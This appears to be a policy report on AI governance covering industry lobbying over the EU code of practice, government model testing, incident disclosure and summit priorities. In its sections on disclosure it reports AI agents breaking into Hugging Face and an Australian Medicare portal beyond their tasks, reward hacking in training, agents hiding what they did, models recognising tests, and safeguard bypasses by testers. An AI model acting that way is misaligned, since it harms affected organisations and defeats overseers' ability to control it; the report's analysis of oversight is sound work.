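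The text did change. The second draft, published in December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks developers would have to assess. Google and Microsoft each sent papers to EU governments asking, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. The two companies also objected to copyright checks on datasets obtained from others. The third draft replaced the second draft's call for "due diligence" on these datasets with the weaker "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

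Politicians as well as companies were pushing in this direction. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act and the first to sign a letter protesting at the third draft, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker text. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European regulation at the Paris summit in February. At the same summit, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", though Meta and Google had criticised it the week before. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government also sent the Commission a letter against the code. News of the letter emerged only in late April, several weeks after the third draft.

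The change on discrimination is the best evidence that lobbying worked, because Google and Microsoft named a specific item and the drafters then moved it. A general turn against regulation would explain that move less well. Still, a group that campaigns against lobbying has an incentive to highlight the requests that succeeded. We would also need to know how many requests the drafters ignored to judge how often companies got their way.

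The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. It has publicly described the code as the work of 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* repeats this description. It can also point to the Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office invite all model developers to help draw up a code, but says only that civil society groups and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise because it included civil society, which the Act didn't require. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

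Complaints about access continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that a few leading American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. That month, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They had found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to model developers. One of the consulting firms had just won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised submissions, but that role could still let them shape what the drafters read.

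The final code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, which has four items: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider threats to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they look for other systemic risks. The final code also dropped the copyright rule about other people's datasets. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five remaining copyright measures, including one that requires developers to respect websites' instructions not to use their content.

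But the industry did not get everything it wanted. A source in AI governance had told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies were resisting external evaluation. The final code still requires developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents. A day after the code's publication, neither Google nor Meta had decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google later signed, as did Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

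So companies very probably influenced the code, but whether they captured it depends on what one thinks the code was for. People who care most about discrimination or authors' rights will think the public lost, while those who worry mainly about biological weapons and loss of control may prefer the shorter list.

A civil society participant explained why the drafters had to listen to the developers: "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke." A threat not to sign can be very effective against a voluntary text, though it would be useless against a binding law. Most of what companies have signed at international meetings is also voluntary, so hosts who want well-known companies to sign have the same reason to make concessions.

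### Standards committees

Companies shape technical standards more directly, by helping to write them. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI to write most of these standards. Of its 143 members, 55% came from companies or consultancies, according to *Bias Baked In*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory.

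That figure measures access. The committee works largely by consensus, so a majority of the seats doesn't automatically produce the text that companies want, and companies that build AI systems may disagree with those that buy them. But standards take years to write, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that some companies were deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies, which would help them if the law couldn't take full effect without the standards.

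Most of this committee's work concerns particular uses of AI rather than the dangers of frontier models. That work is more relevant to the White House Accord, which leaves the six companies that signed it to set the standards for their own audits.

### Lunch with the leaders

Several chief executives ate with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, and no lobbyist has better access than that. It is hard to know what they achieved, because the G7 doesn't publish its drafts. Officials from the G7 governments normally negotiate most of the text before their leaders arrive, so a lunch is more likely to affect what leaders do afterwards than what they sign the next day.

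Some later events would fit that explanation. In July, Altman proposed his US-led forum, and in November Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI signed the Paris Call at President Macron's invitation. But Macron had already brought executives to his AI summit in 2025, so the lunch probably didn't give him the idea of inviting them again. Being invited to the lunch also gave Anthropic little obvious protection, since the US government barred foreigners from using the company's newest models that same month.

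Such occasions may influence leaders more slowly, and in a way that drafts don't show, by making them want to be close to the people who build the technology. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that elected officials sometimes echo executives' views because they want proximity "with the cool tech CEO".

### Help from home governments

Companies can influence negotiations without attending if their government argues for them. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the most general AI models should at first be subject only to codes of conduct, without penalties. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules.

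That month, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) claimed that the large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for these models out of the law. The claim was premature, because in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, although the result was weaker than the European Parliament had wanted.

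The US government can apply pressure that no company could. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies. A threat like this helps the companies whether or not they asked for it, but it is poor evidence that they control the government, because a president who wants to stay ahead of China has his own reasons to oppose foreign rules.

Companies spend heavily to influence governments at home. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in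 the United States, and Meta about $26 million, though Meta also lobbies on many other subjects.

Election spending is much larger. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to back candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its main supporters included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

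### Where companies disagreed or lost

Capture is easiest when an industry's companies agree on what they want, and the mixed response to Amodei's plan showed that AI companies don't agree on whether to slow down. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus". If so, companies should have much more influence on matters like copyright, where most of them want the same thing, than on whether anyone should pause.

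Some companies also ask for binding rules, such as the mandatory outside testing that Amodei wants. Under Stigler's theory, such a rule could favor Anthropic, which can afford the tests, over smaller rivals that may not be able to. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the cost. The researchers also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

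*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against centralised government regulation, but doubts that technology companies are especially keen on new barriers. It says that large technology firms have more often used existing rules than tried to create new ones. It adds that other groups could capture an AI regulator. AI may threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors and universities, and they could ask for restrictions in the name of safety. Reducing companies' influence might therefore still leave other private interests shaping the rules.

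Companies have also failed to get several policies they wanted. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted Congress to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic opposed the ban, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The same month, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the European Commission had refused companies' requests to delay enforcement of the AI Act. At the Security Council in September 2026, the executives asked for common international standards, but the US government rejected their request.

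Two of these defeats did not last. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU also eventually postponed part of the AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect. Companies can keep lobbying after they lose a vote, which campaign groups with one or two people following the subject often can't do.

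### Which stages the evidence covers

Drafting has the best evidence of the four stages at which a participant can influence talks. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the EU, which published its drafts, so outsiders could compare them with what companies had asked for. Nothing similar is available for the Bletchley, Seoul or Delhi declarations, so it would be rash to assume that companies had the same success there, or that they had none.

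The evidence on agendas is mostly expert opinion. Fifteen of 17 interviews is a strong result, but those experts were discussing American policy in early 2024. Showing influence over an international agenda would require finding a subject that a host added or dropped after hearing from a company. The host's letters and early drafts of the programme might reveal this, and governments could publish them after each summit.

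Companies know more than governments about their own models, but the study of public comments suggests that they don't overwhelm regulators with documents, at least in public. What they say in private and what they leave out would matter more.

The texts of the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley statement on testing both leave most of the last stage, carrying out and checking what was agreed, to the developers. No one has proved whether companies won this role by lobbying or governments gave it to them because so few officials could have done the testing.

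## Whether governments can judge AI risk without relying on companies

To take over the testing of frontier models, officials would first need access to them. Developers hold much of the evidence about how dangerous their models are, and outsiders often don't know that a model exists.

### What each side can see

Only the developer has a model before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the unreleased one was the main driver. The developer also has the training records, which can explain why a model misbehaves. OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules of a task, which could have taught them to do it again. This would be very hard to learn by questioning the finished model.

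OpenAI's internal incident logs also contained warnings. According to Sabin, in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI included both warnings in the technical report it published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal without the companies' help. Anyone can question a released model, and researchers can study one with published weights as thoroughly as their computers allow. Victims of an attack also have their own records of it. The Straits Times article *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed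 the site on 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were probably OpenAI's, though nobody found evidence that the May attempt succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event, but researchers said the activity went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

Governments can investigate AI incidents independently only if someone is looking for them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach of a Medicare website "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

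### How an institute gets to test a model

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has no legal power to make developers share a model or delay a release, so it has to negotiate access with each one.

The company and the institute first agree on confidentiality and on what the institute may do with the model. Some days or weeks before release, the company gives the institute's testers a nearly finished version. Ideally it also provides a version without safeguards, so that the testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. The testers set the model tasks, try to defeat its safeguards and send the company their results. The company can then fix the problems they found or release the model anyway.

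The quality of a government's test depends on what the company agrees to. A company can offer three days instead of three weeks, withhold the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or object to publication. When the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, they cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

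Even so, the British institute has found things that governments would want to know. By December 2025 its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every model they had tried. They also reported progress. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-guarded company.

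The institute's most worrying result of 2026 came from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in a simulation, with the company's cyber safeguards off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute probably could not have measured this without OpenAI's help. The results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

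Testing just before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and the Australian sites during internal training and testing. An institute that first saw the models shortly before release would have missed both incidents.

### Where the law compels disclosure

California and the European Union impose binding duties on frontier developers, while the US federal government relies on a voluntary process, according to a comparison described in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

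Under California's SB 53, a large developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition of an incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack might meet the second description, but the Medicare breach injured nobody and probably meets neither. California can keep the reports confidential, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim.

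EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. These duties cover models on the European market, so they are hard to apply to an experimental model that a company never intends to sell, like the one in the Medicare case.

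On 10 November 2026 the Australian government said it would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue and to open the models to evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* adds that a new regulator would evaluate models independently, and that companies that report promptly could expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible, because a company that expects a fine for every report has a reason not to look hard for incidents.

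None of this is law yet, though the government said in September that it hoped to pass legislation in early 2027. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) points out that the government's November announcement did not set deadlines or penalties, or define when a model counts as out of control.

### Two incidents as a test of disclosure

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases show how much a developer told others when the law mostly left that choice to the company. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's report on the Hugging Face case, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company, but sources say OpenAI*, relied on Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The Medicare case is better documented because the Australian government released almost 100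 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by date. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a review of past training and testing |
| When OpenAI knew | Between 16 and 20 July | By 12 August |
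| When the victim heard from OpenAI | On or around 20 July | 10 September, in an email that staff read the next day |
| When the government knew | The FBI knew before OpenAI had noticed | Minister's office on 17 September, prime minister's office on 19 September |
| When the public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Who investigated | Both companies, METR and the Alabama attorney general | OpenAI, Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government taskforce and a parliamentary committee |

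OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. Only the first delay could have been a technical problem. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. He said it would now notify victims even when it didn't fully understand what had happened. In October, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also said it would support a mandatory disclosure law.

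The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the message for nearly 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact as low. Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard about the flaw on 19 September, after a minister's aide asked whether the agency had involved it. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI's email arrived, according to HeadTopics, when the company had already known about the breach for weeks.

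Officials also passed on OpenAI's assurances before they had finished checking them. The company had said by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials. Officials told the minister much the same on 18 September, while the agency's cybersecurity team was still checking its own logs. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the apology, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

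Something similar happened with three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. Marles described those visits as "entirely normal" and said the agents had seen only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI said in its apology that one site had returned internal system logs and that it was unclear how much of the data from another should have been accessible. There is no sign that the agents saw anybody's medical records in any of these cases. But ministers had twice reassured people, or been about to, based on an account that later changed.

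A government may have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the information security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A law that requires companies to report incidents to the government should therefore also set out when the public will be told.

OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations worldwide as part of its search for past incidents, according to Information Age. The week before the parliamentary hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The British institute's budget of roughly £66 million a year would cover about six months of spending at that rate. Anthropic told the committee it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government sites, but the committee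 had no independent records to check this against.

### What scientific panels can add

The UN's scientific panel gives governments an account of AI risk that no developer controls. Its members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Company employees may serve if they declare their interests. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its science or approve its findings.

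The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot require a company to hand over unpublished data. Its preliminary report in July acknowledged that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data from companies, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. The panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the Hugging Face attack, drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel published it on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR released their reports. So the panel can work quickly once evidence is public, but it could not have examined the warnings from May and June while OpenAI kept them private.

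The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could produce it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three came together that summer in a real system. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI blamed neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

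The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Ressa says the panel includes a finding only when scientists broadly agree on it, which makes its warnings more credible but may delay them. According to the brief, no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a good reason for companies as well as governments to pool incident reports, since OpenAI, for example, cannot see Anthropic's logs.

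The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, is older than the UN panel. Bengio chairs it as well. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and several international organisations. The British institute hosts its secretariat. The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers AI's benefits and wider effects.

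The UN panel has a better claim to speak to every country, because the General Assembly appointed it. The International AI Safety Report has a more experienced team, which works beside people who test models. But both groups mainly assess evidence that others have produced, so neither replaces an inspector with access to a company's records. Bengio leads both, so governments should give agreement between them less weight than agreement between entirely separate groups.

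Guterres responded to the September brief by encouraging experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage further with the panel's work, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. These experts could share unpublished knowledge with the panel, but only what their employers allow.

### Countries without testers

Few governments have an institute like Britain's. The UN panel reported that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven".

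Many governments lack the means to deal with even ordinary cyberattacks. In its 2024 cybersecurity index, the International Telecommunication Union counted 139 countries with an active national incident response team, which traces attacks and helps contain them. About 55 countries had none. If an AI agent broke into a ministry in one of those countries, officials might not notice, and a company trying to warn them might not know whom to call.

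A government needs more than a team, as Australia's nine days show. Small countries could share an evaluation centre instead of each trying to hire the same scarce engineers, and could rely on a trusted neighbour's results for the most expensive tests. They would then depend on another government, which is still better than depending on companies if that government has no model to sell, but less of an improvement if it is racing to build one.

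### What money and law could change

Governments, at least in rich countries, could most easily reduce their dependence on companies by spending money to hire testers, buy computing time and watch their own websites more closely. Money alone would not get testers into a developer's offices, so a law would help most there. It could give an institute access to models during training, require companies to keep records of what their agents do, set deadlines for telling victims, and let the institute publish its findings without the company's permission.

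Inspectors with such access would not have to repeat OpenAI's entire search. Suppose a company has records of a million agent runs, including 50 in which an agent broke into an outside system. Inspectors who pick 10,000 runs at random, and recognise a break-in when they see one, have about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If they check 100,000, the chance is above 99%. A company that knew this would find it risky to claim it had no incidents. But the method works only if the records are complete, and inspectors would need the company's engineers to explain how it makes and stores them.

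A law also has much less force outside the country that passed it. Australia can threaten to keep OpenAI's products off its market, but it can't send inspectors into a Californian data centre without American help. Other governments can't easily judge Washington's decisions either. The American order in June followed reports that someone had bypassed a safeguard on Anthropic's newest models. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. It also notes that the order raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it.

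Even with full access, governments would not know everything about the risks. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Developers have this problem too, and they don't always know what their agents are doing. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, so it had nothing to disclose. A reporting deadline would have helped Australia during those weeks only if the law had also required the company to monitor its agents while they ran.

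## How safety is weighed against other priorities

A government that understood the risks of AI perfectly would still have to decide how much economic growth or military advantage to give up for safety. Most people at the talks want several things from AI policy. They want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop. They want to reduce the harm AI already does, such as when software picks which workers to dismiss, a biased system turns down a loan, police use AI to watch a crowd, or a chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself. They also want economic growth, access to AI for poorer countries, and national security, which can mean keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists or staying ahead of a rival.

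### Where the aims conflict

Giving poorer countries access to AI can conflict with preventing a catastrophe. If a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, a university in Nairobi can run it on its own computers, adapt it to Swahili, and keep using it even if the United States bars foreigners from American models. But someone who wants help making a dangerous pathogen can download the same files and remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor how they use the model nor recall the files.

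Other measures serve both safety and fairness. If a law made companies keep full records of what their AI agents do, an investigator could trace how an agent got into a hospital's network. A rejected job applicant could use the same kind of records to show that an agent had screened out people with foreign names. Safety and fairness would still compete for time at a two-day summit.

The most bitter argument is between people who worry mainly about present harms and people who worry mainly about catastrophes. Suppose a government can spend a sum either on checking medical AI, which would save 1,000 lives, or on reducing the risk of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. Lowering that risk by one in 10,000 would save 10,000 lives on average, but lowering it by one in a million would save only 100. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so two ministers who value every life equally could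 reasonably choose differently.

Present harms have the advantage of being measurable. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research showing that, after the release of ChatGPT, advertisements on freelance websites for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to those for manual work. The paper argues that the disruption of people's work may be the greatest immediate risk from AI, and that safety researchers have neglected it. However, it is a position paper, and the fall in advertisements is far short of mass unemployment.

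### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments' stated priorities changed a good deal over the four summits. The UK government, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the first three declarations in full, and the Indian government published the fourth.

| Summit | Dangers named | What governments undertook on safety | What else they stressed |
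|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and national policies that include safety testing | Human rights, fairness, privacy, help for developing countries |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Work out thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit; promote outside evaluation | Innovation and inclusivity |
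| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to information integrity | Keep addressing those risks and continue work on transparency | Access, open models, jobs, energy use, market concentration |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Security of AI systems, in general terms | Take note of a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks | Access to computing power, skills, science, economic development |

Britain, as host, chose the narrow focus at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 to discuss AI risks, including existential ones, and announced the summit two weeks later. The executives may well have influenced him, but independent scientists such as Bengio were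 giving similar warnings that spring.

Critics of the Bletchley summit are right that it gave present harms lower priority, but wrong to say it ignored them. The governments there called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", but both items on their agenda for action concerned frontier AI.

South Korea and Britain widened the agenda for Seoul, announcing beforehand that countries would also discuss innovation and how to share AI's benefits equally, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Safety still received the most space in the ministers' statement, with six paragraphs against four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The ministers also described severe risks more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had, giving the example of a model that deceives people or copies itself without permission. Their plan to develop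 proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit was the most specific safety commitment in any of the four declarations.

The Paris statement contains no such proposals and does not mention thresholds. The first of its six priorities was access. The second was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety was one of seven qualities listed together. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, including the companies' promises to set limits on severe risks. However, they took some present harms more seriously than before, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

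France, as host, pushed for most of this. Macron renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and on its eve he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. Not all the companies supported the change. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to security risks and to AI's effects on jobs.

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit (Business Standard, 2025), put development at the centre of its own summit in Delhi. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. The governments welcomed voluntary, industry-led measures and set no thresholds or deadlines. Several companies also promised there to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Better testing in neglected languages would make models safer, but it doesn't replace a limit on severe risk.

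More countries signed as the safety terms became weaker. Twenty-seven countries signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, 58 signed the Paris statement, and more than 90 signed the Delhi declaration. Part of the reason is that Britain and South Korea invited fewer countries to their summits. But countries also sign a text more easily when it requires little of them. The United States signed in Delhi even though Kratsios told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

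### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris

The Paris statement was the only one of the four that the United States and Britain both declined to sign, and they gave nearly opposite reasons.

A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following the American lead.

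A note above the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The organisers could have replied that this limit excluded national security, but the reply would have been weak. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul had worked under the same limit and still addressed cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a terrorist can misuse a civilian model. Britain's objection to the Paris statement did not extend to every kind of safety, since it said when renaming its AI Safety Institute days later that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

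The American reasons come mainly from JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments, without naming China, which signed the statement.

Britain thought the statement did not address security adequately, while Vance disliked the whole emphasis on danger and regulation. Stronger language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but stronger commitments to regulate would have made the United States even less likely to do so.

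### What governments and others asked the UN for

The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions from governments, companies, campaigners and academics before its first Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, computers and institutions to use and oversee AI.

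This "ranking" was based on how many respondents ticked each theme. On the form, which the OECD (2026) reproduces in its submission, respondents were asked to choose up to four of seven themes that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement". If 80 of 100 governments had ticked capacity-building and 78 had ticked safety, capacity-building would have come first even though nearly four-fifths of governments had also chosen safety. Respondents could also take "active engagement" to mean the themes they worked on themselves. Training officials is ordinary work for a government but much less so for a campaign group.

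The safety option was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which can cover almost anything, so ticking it did not mean supporting a summit about catastrophic risks. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, discussed human rights under the heading of AI safety. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* puts social scoring, in which a state grades its citizens' behaviour, next to AI that makes chemical or nuclear threats worse.

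Even so, the result is a problem for the view that governments are the natural guardians of safety. The case for letting governments decide rests on their legal power and voters' ability to remove them, but neither guarantees that they will put safety first. Voters in a poor country may reasonably care more about clinics and jobs than about an AI model developed in California. If their government does its job and follows their wishes, someone else will have to argue for safety.

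Rich governments had other priorities too. The European Union asked the Dialogue to focus on responsible innovation, human rights, capacity-building and making countries' rules compatible, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. The EU already has a law on frontier models, so it may have felt less need to raise safety at the UN.

Some capacity-building also makes people safer. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Digital Futures Lab in India, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed divides in AI. Developing countries need help with evaluations and incident reporting, according to eTrade for all. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for money for capacity-building and for agreed "red lines", uses of AI that every country would treat as unacceptable. A new data centre or a coding course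 does much less for safety, but the same tick-box covered all kinds of capacity-building.

The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue listed four areas where views were converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. The list does not include loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although one of the four discussion groups was about safe and secure AI. The timing may have mattered, since submissions closed on 30 April and the Dialogue ended on 7 July, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same form might get different answers for the 2027 session.

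### Whether talk of catastrophe puts off regulation

Critics have argued since the Bletchley summit that companies like to talk about distant catastrophes because it delays rules on the products they sell today. If a danger is years away and only experts understand it, governments will probably pay for more research, which companies would much prefer to a ban on biased hiring software.

Yew and Judge (2025) make the related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety evaluations, techniques for training models to behave well, and open releases of models can all be used to try to change upcoming laws. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that programmers can use code to reduce the burden the law places on them, as the developers of file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright. A company can design a product to fall outside an existing law, or it can try to influence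 a law before it is passed.

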